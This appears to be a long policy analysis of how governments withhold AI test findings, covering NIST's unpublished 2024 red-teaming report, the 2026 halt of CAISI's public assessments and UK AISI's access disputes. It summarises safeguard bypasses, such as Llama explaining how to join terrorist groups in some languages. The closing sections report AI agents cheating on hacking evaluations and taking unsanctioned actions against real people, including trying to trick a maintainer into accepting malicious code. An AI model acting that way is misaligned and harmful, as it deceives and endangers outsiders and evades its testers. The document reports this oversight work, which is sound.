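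On 20 March 1996 the government told Parliament that ten young people had a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that BSE was the likely cause. Many people concluded that ministers had been lying for years. Phillips found that the government had not lied about BSE, but that its campaign to reassure the public was a mistake that left people feeling betrayed, according to a summary by the Health Foundation, a British charity. Officials had believed the risk to humans was remote. They did not trust the public to stay as calm as they were, and they feared that each new piece of data would set off a food scare or, worse, a vaccine scare. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* nevertheless called the 16-volume report an indictment of a culture of secrecy.

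Officials had some reason to fear a vaccine scare, because parents who refuse a vaccine put their children at real risk. But they were relying on their early belief that BSE was no danger to people, and secrecy made it harder for anyone to discover that they were wrong. Sincere officials can do as much harm through secrecy as dishonest ones, and they are probably harder to stop because they feel no guilt.

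### The red-teaming exercise of October 2024

The best-known unpublished finding about AI in the United States comes from a two-day red-teaming exercise in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody hostile does. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises AI testing. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), the organisers chose testers from the 30 highest scorers among 457 participants in an earlier online round. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays a WIRED investigation, gives the number at the event as about 40, so some may have joined by another route.

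The testers attacked Meta's open-weight model Llama, Anote's platform for building AI models, Synthesia's generator of video avatars and a security system from Robust Intelligence. They found 139 new ways to get around the safeguards. Llama, for instance, would explain how to join terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The testers also tried NIST AI 600-1, the institute's own guide to the risks of generative AI, and reported that some of its categories were too vague to use.

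The organisers completed a report near the end of the Biden administration, and NIST never published it. WIRED described its contents in August 2025, and a participant wrote about the article in a blog post titled *unofficial publication* (2025). Kennedy and colleagues, who include several of the organisers, described the design that October but gave none of the results. They named NIST as their partner in the online round but described their partner in the Arlington event only as an "undisclosed U.S. government partner".

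Some people did hear the findings. Staff from the four companies attended and could start repairs at once. In another post, *Red Teaming 2*, the same blogger mentions conversations with people from NIST, the federal cybersecurity agency and the White House science office. A private warning to Synthesia may have been enough for its customers. But a small company that ran its own copy of Llama for Telugu-speaking customers had no representative in Arlington, and Meta could not repair that copy.

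NIST's reason for holding the report back is still disputed. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST wanted to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected hostility to anything connected with diversity, equity and inclusion. Others thought the government now cared more about weapons of mass destruction. *NIST's Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (Metaverse Post, 2025) adds that others thought the government wanted closer ties with technology companies. Metaverse Post, a weak source that mostly covers cryptocurrency, also reports that NIST withheld several other AI documents for similar reasons. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

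A former NIST employee told WIRED that publishing such work had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. Both accounts can be true. If officials already found it hard to get an awkward report cleared, and expected new superiors to like it even less, they could have shelved it without being ordered to. The timing fits, since the report was ready before or around the change of government. But most of the people who gave these explanations were anonymous, and at least some were guessing about a decision they did not take part in. Political caution is the best-supported explanation so far, though no document has confirmed it.

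Another possible motive is that the testers had criticised NIST's own guide, and agencies rarely like publishing such criticism. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration called for red-teaming much like the Arlington exercise, but it also told NIST to revise a related framework and remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. An official who expected a rewrite might have seen little point in publishing complaints about the old version.

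NIST did publish the results of the earlier round, in November 2025. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, covers seven applications from five organisations. Testers tried to make the applications reveal the endings of television series, suggest recipes with forbidden ingredients or invent travel directions. NIST (2025) told the red-teamers that the television spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information. The ARIA report's example scores identify the applications only by letter. In the final ratings, annotators recorded 49 cases in which safeguards were broken and 218 in which they held.

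So the new administration did not withhold everything from the programme. The published report took about a year, which shows that NIST can be slow even with harmless material, but almost two years have now passed since the Arlington exercise, and its report is still unpublished. The two reports differ mostly in content. The published one deals with recipes and letters of the alphabet, while the unpublished one covers terrorist groups, personal data and well-known products. That material would worry an official who feared politicians or companies, and also one who feared helping attackers.

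### When secrecy is justified

The best argument for withholding a finding is that nobody can undo publication. Officials who wrongly hold back a safe report can release it later, but they can't take back a recipe for a weapon once people have copied it. An official who is unsure should therefore lean towards waiting when the possible harm is very large, even if it is unlikely.

The argument for withholding details is strongest for the steps of an attack and for biological detail, such as which of several methods a model recommended and how it solved a problem that usually defeats amateurs. A patient reader could also combine details that look harmless separately. One table might identify the model, another the kind of request that worked, and a footnote the language. Testing bodies have a further reason to keep the tasks themselves secret. If developers train their models on the tasks, the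 next score will measure memorization instead of ability.

| What the report contains | Harm if published | What officials could still release | When the reason for secrecy ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of an attack | Readers can copy it | Success rates, the type of attack, who is at risk | When safeguards reliably stop it |
| Biological or chemical detail | Helps somebody make a weapon | A general judgement of how much the model helped | Possibly never |
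| A flaw that nobody has repaired | Attackers use it first | That a repair is coming, and by when | When users have the repair |
| An immature measurement | False alarm or false comfort | That a test is under way, and when results are due | When the checks are complete |

Unfixed flaws are much harder to handle in open-weight models, because the developer can't change copies on other people's machines. If a testing body waited until every copy was safe, it would never publish, but publishing the attack would expose everyone who hadn't replaced their copy. The best compromise is probably a warning that names the model and the affected languages but omits the prompts, though this gives attackers a hint.

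Immature measurement is the easiest ground for withholding findings to abuse, because every measurement has flaws. In 2007 the British home secretary withheld a Bristol University study that opposed raising the minimum age for a marriage visa from 18 to 21. She complained of unsupported statements, unclear terms and a biased sample. Two outside reviewers shared these concerns, so her complaint was more than an excuse. The researchers revised the study, but the Home Office still did not publish it, so they had to publish it themselves. The government raised the age in 2008. The Supreme Court ruled against the change in 2011 because the home secretary had no robust evidence that it would deter forced marriages. Sedley thought the government should have published the study in 2007 with its criticisms attached.

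Sensitive research can be published safely if people plan for it. Sedley describes a project on how well British organisations were prepared for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Some people worried that even the questions might reveal weaknesses. Researchers and officials met beforehand to agree on the questions, the methods and how to communicate the results, and the findings were then published promptly and in full.

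### How secrecy serves an agency

In the 1990s Congress set up a commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat, to examine government secrecy. Its members, who included the conservative Republican Jesse Helms, agreed unanimously. Their 1997 report accepted that some secrecy saves lives. But its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* described secrecy as a form of government regulation that is unusual because the public can't know how much of it there is or what it contains. A company that thinks a safety rule is foolish can read it and complain, but people can't complain about the classification of a report they don't know exists.

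Moynihan attributed the problem to how organisations work. He began his testimony to Congress, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online, with the German sociologist Max Weber, who had argued that officials gain power by keeping what they know to themselves. On this view, secrecy is useful to an agency whether or not it protects anybody, because it shields the agency's staff from critics and makes other officials depend on them. The commission also warned that excessive secrecy leaves policymakers themselves poorly informed. An AI testing body could classify a finding for good reasons and still leave the officials who buy AI for hospitals or schools unaware of it, because most of them have no security clearance.

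The Moynihan Commission proposed that information stay classified for only ten years unless an agency certified again that it needed protection. After 30 years, agencies would have to release it unless they could show that disclosure would cause demonstrable harm, as Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Moynihan Commission calls overhaul secrecy system* reported. Even ten years would be very long for an AI finding, since a model may be obsolete within one or two. The commission's main recommendation was a law to govern classification, in place of rules that presidents write themselves. Nearly 20 years later, Blanton (2016), in *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today*, told Congress that most of the commission's recommendations had never been carried out.

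### Would a redacted version still do the harm?

An official who wants to withhold a report should be able to say what harm its release would do and which passages would cause it. Someone can then check whether the report would still cause that harm with those passages removed. If it would not, the official has reason to withhold only those passages.

By this test, there was little case for keeping the whole Arlington report secret. NIST could have left out the prompts that worked and published the number of successful attacks, the kinds of harm and the criticism of its own guide, none of which would have helped an attacker much. The four languages are a harder case, since naming them would tell attackers where to start but would also tell every company that uses Llama what to repair. NIST has since publicly discussed lessons from a much bigger exercise, in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent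 Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The test can't establish why NIST withheld the report, but it makes security an unconvincing reason for withholding all of it, and none of the insiders who spoke to WIRED seems to have given that reason.

Sometimes officials can prevent the harm they fear only by deleting the finding itself. If the Atomic Energy Commission had removed every technical detail from its 1965 update, the figure of 45,000 deaths would still have frightened people. In such cases, officials are usually trying to control how readers react, and they could do so more honestly by explaining the number. Biology is an exception, because simply knowing that an approach works can help somebody build a weapon. It is then right to remove the conclusion too, though officials could still tell the public that they had found a serious problem with a model, without saying what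 it was.

Redaction can also mislead. When the editors of the 2002 white paper on Iraq cut the words "we judge", they changed what readers believed, even though those words would not have helped an enemy. Anyone who cuts a report for security should therefore mark the cuts and check that the remaining text supports the same conclusion as the full report.

An agency that decides whether to withhold its own report has an interest in the outcome. In July 2014 the British environment ministry answered a request for its study of shale gas by releasing it with large sections blacked out. MPs and campaigners accused it of hiding evidence that drilling would lower house prices. The ministry argued that disclosing early thinking could close down discussion among officials, which is a different harm from a risk to security. In June 2015 the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator who can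 overrule departments on such requests, ordered the ministry to release the whole study. It did so on 1 July, almost a year after releasing the redacted version.

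## The halt of public AI test reports in Washington in 2026

The British environment ministry had to defend its redactions to a regulator who could overrule it. No comparable official has ruled on the decision to stop CAISI's public assessments in June 2026, and the White House has answered questions about it only in general terms. Public information about the decision comes from official pages, letters from members of Congress and press reports, many of which rely on unnamed sources.

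### A new name and a four-day director

When Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, he presented the change as a release from restrictions. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in a U.S. Department of Commerce statement. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* noted that the unit's main job stayed more or less the same. The department put the unit in charge of unclassified evaluations, which left room for public reports such as the one on DeepSeek.

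In April 2026, four days after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, began leading CAISI, the White House asked him to resign. Some unnamed officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times carried. Chris Fall replaced Burns.

At about the same time, Lutnick reportedly invited two White House officials to manage CAISI with him: Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. CNA cites this claim at second hand from an unnamed senior Commerce official, who might prefer people to think that the White House's growing role was Commerce's own idea.

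On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give government scientists new models to test before release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the announcement's web page had disappeared by the afternoon of 11 May. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. People familiar with the matter later told the Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order. Two sources told Transformer that the testing itself had continued.

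### The June order and the halt

President Trump cancelled the first planned signing of Executive Order 14409 because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He signed it on 2 June. The order asks companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, but they may refuse.

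The order gave the central testing job to agencies other than CAISI. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, described the arrangement in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios. The Treasury Secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. They also decide how capable a model must be to fall under the process. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, so even a private warning to a developer needs the director's permission.

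On 9 June the Journal reported that officials including Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration put the order into effect. CAISI could continue to test models and work with other agencies. The Journal's only sources for this were unnamed people familiar with the matter. If their account is right, officials withheld findings from the public but not from the government, and meant the halt to be temporary. A national-security memo that the White House released in early June named security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI.

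When the Journal asked about the halt, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston did not deny it. She said that many agencies were helping to carry out the president's AI agenda and that the whole administration was "working closely together". She added that Cairncross was doing excellent work to protect Americans while promoting innovation.

### Eighteen days of restrictions on Mythos and Fable

Three days after the Journal's report, the Commerce Department invoked a rarely used power to restrict two of Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) described these events in a letter of 3 August. They wrote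 that the department had cited an undisclosed security concern, which officials later described as a narrow jailbreak. The department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. OpenAI also limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after talks with the administration.

Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on these decisions. Officials reportedly briefed Fall on what Anthropic's model could do, and his office seems to have tested it a few days before the shutdown. He later held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But Transformer attributed the outcome to a struggle between people with influence over the president. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while Ryan Baasch of the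 National Economic Council pushed for terms that industry would like better.

The public therefore had no government test results to judge the shutdown by. People might have wanted to know how often the jailbreak worked, how much it helped an attacker, and whether it also worked on rival companies' models. CAISI may have had some of the answers, and could have published success rates without describing the jailbreak. Its results could have shown that the restrictions were sensible or excessive, and the lack of publication doesn't indicate which.

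### What CAISI published after the halt

The halt was partial. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and a joint report with UK AISI on Kimi K3 on 23 July, only a week after that model's release. Officials may have lifted the June instruction by then, or made an exception for Chinese models. Neither CAISI nor the White House has said which.

The Associated Press wrote in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. That may be true of the autumn, but not of the whole period since June. A gap of a few months is, by itself, weak evidence of a halt. CAISI's reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in December 2025 and May 2026, were also several months apart, and nobody had reported a halt then.

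The official timetable is a better reason for suspicion. Officials reportedly wanted CAISI to stay silent while they carried out the June order, and the White House finished the order's testing framework by the beginning of August. If they were waiting only for the framework, CAISI should then have been free to publish again. But the order had other parts, and the administration may still have been working on those.

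### A confidential framework and another new name

The White House kept the framework confidential. In August MeriTalk reported that the administration had not said what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, asked the White House to release it. CBS News later found that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or reveal that one had taken place.

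OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". A company that had a bad experience could choose not to mention its review. Secrecy is much easier to justify for the test questions than for the list of reviewed models.

CAISI also lost its director in July, when Fall resigned about three months after taking over. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.

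On 29 September Trump signed an executive order that adopted "super intelligence" as the government's term for AI. The same day he announced a voluntary accord with AI companies. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them. By 30 September NIST had retitled its general page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017). CAISI had become CAISSI by 12 October.

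Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. His three vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The force has 120 days to report to Trump and Wiles, so its report is due in early 2027. Under its reported charter, it will consider whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards, though such a requirement would not by itself give the public any more information.

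At the same time, control of CAISSI moved closer to the White House. The plan to put three of its senior officials under Kratsios and Cairncross became public on 12 October, when a White House official told The Information about coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that a White House office had recently asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally, citing two former government officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The two stories probably describe the same change. A White House official and former officials worried about the staff have little reason to invent the same story, so the change is fairly well supported, though no named source has confirmed it.

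Critics told the Associated Press that the executive branch might politicize decisions about AI safety and that somebody might change or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more money, though no additional money had arrived by November. The Mythos episode gives their argument some weight, because CAISI had tested the model and its director still had less influence than people with better access to the president. But Cairncross, one of the two officials gaining control, reportedly helped stop the public reports. Senior officials could start paying more attention to CAISI's findings while the public sees fewer of them.

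In the newest development, in early December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that AI companies had met officials to discuss how to carry out the September accord. The companies promised to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 and judge whether they are keeping to the accord. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, had asked in the Associated Press story what role government testing would have if companies hired their own evaluators, and the December plans leave that question unanswered.

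### Who wanted what

| Person or body | Position | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sean Cairncross, National Cyber Director | More weight for security in testing; told CAISI to stop publishing | Unnamed sources |
| Scott Bessent, Treasury Secretary | More weight for security in testing; later pressed for Anthropic's models to return | Press accounts, partly unnamed sources |
| Howard Lutnick, Commerce Secretary | A unit that helps innovators; invited White House officials to co-manage it | His own statement; an unnamed Commerce official |
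| David Sacks, venture capitalist and White House adviser | Testing that would not slow releases, whoever did it | Press accounts of his warnings |
| NSA and CISA | Gained a role in classified testing; no reported campaign for it | The June order |
| OpenAI | A stronger CAISI with more money and duties | Its own policy proposals |
| Anthropic | Negotiated an end to the restrictions; no reported position on the halt | The senators' letter |

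The two sides did not divide neatly into supporters and opponents of the AI industry. OpenAI defended the government's testers, and its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, praised their technical skill. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to defend them, because it had worked with CAISI since the Biden administration, while security officials new to the job might have judged a model too risky and delayed its release. Bessent wanted security to count for more in evaluations, but he also helped Anthropic get its models back.

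### Four explanations for the halt

Events roughly fit a dispute over authority, in which CAISI would keep testing while someone else took over its powers. The June order gave three other agencies a classified version of work that some officials thought CAISI was already doing. Some officials told the Journal that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations, and some resented his growing influence. These officials may have been on the losing side, so their account should be read with some caution.

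Lutnick's reported invitation to Cairncross also complicates this explanation. If Cairncross was already helping to manage CAISI, he was giving orders to his own unit in June and no longer had to defeat it as a rival. Rivalry explains who controls the reports better than it explains why they stopped, since a new manager could have kept publishing them and taken the credit.

The reported instruction covered model assessments in general, with no exception for harmless results. A halt for security reasons should mainly have affected details that help attackers, and officials should have been able to say when it would end. The timing does support a security explanation, because powerful new models such as Mythos could carry out cyberattacks. A short pause while agencies agreed on what to classify would have been reasonable.

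CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 also makes it hard to believe that security required complete silence. CAISI found that the model, which anyone can download, never refused to help write software attacks in ten tests. The report also includes American models' scores with their extra filters switched off. Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Anthropic's model, scored 57.2% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench, well over twice GLM-5.2's score. If officials could safely release those scores in July, they could probably have released similar ones in June, though they may have needed the weeks between to decide what was safe.

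If fear of slowing the industry caused the halt, bad news about American models should have disappeared while reports on Chinese models continued. Both July reports fit this, since they criticised the Chinese models' safeguards and ranked the models behind the leading American ones. However, CAISI was already publishing reports on Chinese models before the halt, including DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking. Easy access to open-weight models and the instructions in the AI Action Plan are enough to explain this focus on Chinese models.

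A wish to spare companies also fits poorly with the positions of the people involved. The officials who reportedly wanted the halt were those who cared most about security, and a leading AI company was defending CAISI. Days later the same administration forced Anthropic to switch off two products, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to avoid slowing the industry. A wish to spare companies better explains the confidential framework, because Trump had already refused to sign an earlier order that he thought might slow them down.

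The quarrel with Anthropic does not explain the halt well, though it may explain why Burns had to leave. An administration that wanted to punish Anthropic could have kept publishing reports and used them to criticise the company's models. The agreements that disappeared from the Commerce website were with three of Anthropic's competitors. In July the unit also published a table in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview came first on five of nine benchmarks, which was good publicity for the company.

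| Event | Territory | Security | Sparing industry | Quarrel with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns's removal | Possible | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Deleted page on testing agreements | Strong | Possible | Possible | Weak |
| Halt on public assessments | Strong | Possible | Weak | Weak |
| Restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Possible | Strong | Very weak | Possible |
| July reports on Chinese models | Possible | Possible | Strong | Weak |
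| Confidential framework | Possible | Possible | Strong | Weak |

Rivalry could explain every event in the table, but that is only weak evidence for it, because almost any decision gives somebody more control. A struggle over who runs testing, combined with some real concern about security, is still the best fit for the evidence on the halt itself. The written instruction to CAISI, if there was one, would help to settle the matter. It would support the security explanation if it listed kinds of dangerous detail, and the rivalry explanation if it sent every draft to Cairncross's office, whatever its subject.

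### Did anyone change a finding?

The public evidence about CAISI in 2026 concerns findings that the unit did not publish. None of it shows that officials altered a finding. The Associated Press reported a fear that somebody might change results, but gave no example. Officials also do not appear to have removed everything unwelcome from the July reports, since the one on GLM-5.2 still contains praise for that model.

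Someone edited that report after CAISI finished it. The title page is dated 8 July, but a passage on the developer's finances gives the company's market value as of 17 July, the day of publication. The update is harmless, but it shows that the text could still be changed in the nine days before release, and outsiders can't check for other changes without the earlier version.

The lack of a section on Chinese censorship in the GLM-5.2 report raises a more serious question. The AI Action Plan had asked for tests for such censorship, and CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking included results. Security can hardly be the reason for the omission, since knowing that a chatbot avoids questions about Chinese politics does not help anyone break into a computer.

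CAISI may not have run the test, perhaps for lack of time. Or it may have run the test and left out the results, which would be withholding. The omission would be a distortion only if it misled readers about what the report covered. The report says at the start that it assesses capabilities, security and safeguards, so a careful reader would not take it as evidence that there was no censorship.

The clearest candidate for a withheld finding is CAISI's June test of Anthropic's model. Transformer says only that the test seems to have taken place, and CAISI's staff may not have considered the results finished. A public register of tests with completion dates would show whether they were.

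### What Congress asked, and the replies

Senator Ted Budd raised the subject of the missing reports on 26 June, although the Associated Press dated Congress's questions about them to August. He supported the administration's work on security and asked it to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that CAISI's reports helped American researchers and warned businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Four days later, his office issued a press release with a blunter title, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

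The August inquiry that directly addressed the missing reports was a letter sent to Lutnick on the 13th by Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China. He asked for the specific reasons officials had blocked CAISI's assessments, removed the documents on testing agreements and ousted two directors. He also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. The letter is inconsistent about Fall's departure, describing it as a resignation in the opening and as an ouster by the White House in one of the questions. Khanna relied on press reports for the halt, so his letter does not independently confirm it.

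The five senators had written ten days earlier, but mainly about the restrictions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6. They asked which officials judge a model's risk, what part CAISI plays and how a company can challenge a decision. They requested an unclassified response within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, so the administration could have answered in public without revealing secrets. None of these letters is a formal committee investigation, and members of the minority party generally can't, on their own, force officials to hand over documents.

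Khanna set a deadline of 1 September. By early December, no public reply to him, Budd or the five senators had appeared, though the Commerce Department may have replied privately. Its public silence is weak evidence about this particular halt, because the department seems to leave oversight requests unanswered routinely. In October, House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) reported that the department had not formally answered any oversight request from Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, in nearly two years. She gave Lutnick until 6 November to respond.

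## Testing bodies in Britain, the European Union and China

British MPs had trouble getting a meeting with their government's AI testers while Zoe Lofgren was waiting for answers from the Commerce Department. On 7 September 2026 the House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, that the institute had still not confirmed a meeting the committee had requested almost two months earlier, in July. The delay was short by Washington's standards, and the institute had spent part of the summer dealing with a serious incident of its own.

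In Britain, the EU and China, the testers answer to people who also want AI to succeed commercially. The three differ more in how testers get access to models and who decides what the public learns.

| | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | A minister, with close ties to the prime minister | The European Commission | Several ministries, under the Communist Party leadership |
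| What else the superior wants | Investment, growth, good relations with Washington | A stronger European AI industry, calm in trade disputes | Fast development of AI, control of political content |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Legal power to demand it | Legal duty on providers of public services to cooperate |
| Who decides on publication | The institute publishes, but its agreements and ministers' role are unclear | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | Each body for its own work |

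### Who UK AISI answers to

The AI Security Institute's web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) places the institute within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That may be out of date, because Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech by the AI minister, came from the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. If the institute moved with the science brief, its sponsoring department is now also responsible for business and trade.

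The institute also has direct links to the top of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. CAISI had no such link to the president during the Mythos episode. The drawback is that Leung helps to run the tests while advising a politician who may dislike the results.

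UK ministers want several things from the AI Security Institute besides accurate findings. The government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists showing off the institute's "world-leading technical work" among the reasons for publishing its first report on AI trends, in December 2025. DSIT's press release for the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, began its account of the findings with good news about safeguards. The ministry admitted that testers could still get round every system, then reported that finding a general way round a model's safety rules had taken them minutes for one model and several hours for a later one. It called this a roughly 40-fold improvement, although several hours is still less than a working day. The ministry also presented figures on AI's growing skill at hacking and biology as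 headline findings, but placed them further down.

The government also wants money and technology from the companies that UK AISI tests. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give a new government AI laboratory £200m in credits for using their models, according to TVN24's *Pierwsza taka instytucja na świecie. Wielka Brytania przeznaczy miliony*. Nobody has yet announced the terms. The credits are worth more than the £120m of new money promised to UK AISI in the same month, although they probably cost the companies less than their face value. They go to a different body, and there is no sign that they lead to gentler test reports, but they give ministers another reason to stay on good terms with both companies.

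### What developers allow

UK AISI can't make a company hand over a model. Only legislation could change this, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. AISI's voluntary agreements let it test models before release and switch off the filters that normally block help with hacking. Its *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the second permission to its position as a trusted testing partner. The institute tells developers about the weaknesses it finds. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* (2025) says the work is meant to inform governments about risks and help the companies strengthen their systems.

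It is much less clear whether a developer may read, delay or veto the institute's text before publication. Public summaries of the agreements mention no such right, but the contracts could easily contain one. Some kind of review seems likely, because the institute said in February 2024 that it planned to publish only selected results and leave out proprietary or security-sensitive information, and a company is usually the first to know which details are proprietary. Letting a developer correct factual errors would do no harm, but a right to dispute the institute's judgement, or to take as long as it liked over the review, would be much more worrying.

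A company may also publish a testing body's result before the body does. OpenAI released its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, on 3 September. Within days, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software-security company Socket, discussed a UK AISI experiment on the model, apparently relying on OpenAI's document. The institute published its own report on 28 September. For the more than three weeks in between, readers seem to have depended on OpenAI's summary of its own model's misbehaviour. The delay is still poor evidence of suppression, since the main result was already public and the institute may have needed more time.

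### Seventeen days without assured access

UK AISI's access to models proved fragile on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, and that similar American organisations did get access. Anthropic told the institute that nobody outside the United States had the model.

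Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, led by Sean Cairncross, who reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request was consistent with the June executive order, under which the American government was expected to preview models before any other partner, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains.

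Relations between the American and British governments explain Anthropic's exclusion of UK AISI better than revenge by the company does. UK AISI had published an embarrassing report about Mythos 5 only weeks earlier, but the White House's request also covered OpenAI, and a senior American official described it as the policy for every new frontier model.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. They seem to have counted the days between two press reports, so the interruption may have been longer. Ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan announced on 12 October that testing of the latest models was under way. When Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone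 else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported.

This dependence can affect a finding without anyone threatening the institute, because testers who need access to the next model have a reason to describe the current one gently. In November 2026 a Commons committee listed the lack of legal powers to access models among ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee wanted a law to fix these weaknesses and for a regulator to be separate from UK AISI.

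### What UK AISI published anyway

The institute nevertheless published results in 2026 that developers are unlikely to have welcomed. In July it reported cheating by AI models in all of its hacking evaluations. The same month it estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025.

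AISI's most embarrassing report was partly about its own conduct. In July the institute ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the developers' filters. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations, spread over ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to trick the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm.

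Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and Sol in one of its 35, or about 3%. These rates are rough guides at best because the runs weren't independent. Some agents found and used things that earlier ones had left online.

The institute admitted several faults. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible to solve by legitimate means. The institute had no purpose-built monitoring on the runs, so it noticed the behaviour only on 28 July, three days after it began. It then stopped everything within an hour, and later said it would ask METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, for an independent review.

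This report is good evidence that the institute will publish bad news about itself, though some of the story would probably have come out anyway. The agents had left traces on a public website, and the institute had to warn GitHub, which runs the site, and the people its agents had contacted. The institute also played down the incident slightly in places. It opened with agents acting against real people, but its advice to the public says the incident "occurred in a controlled evaluation".

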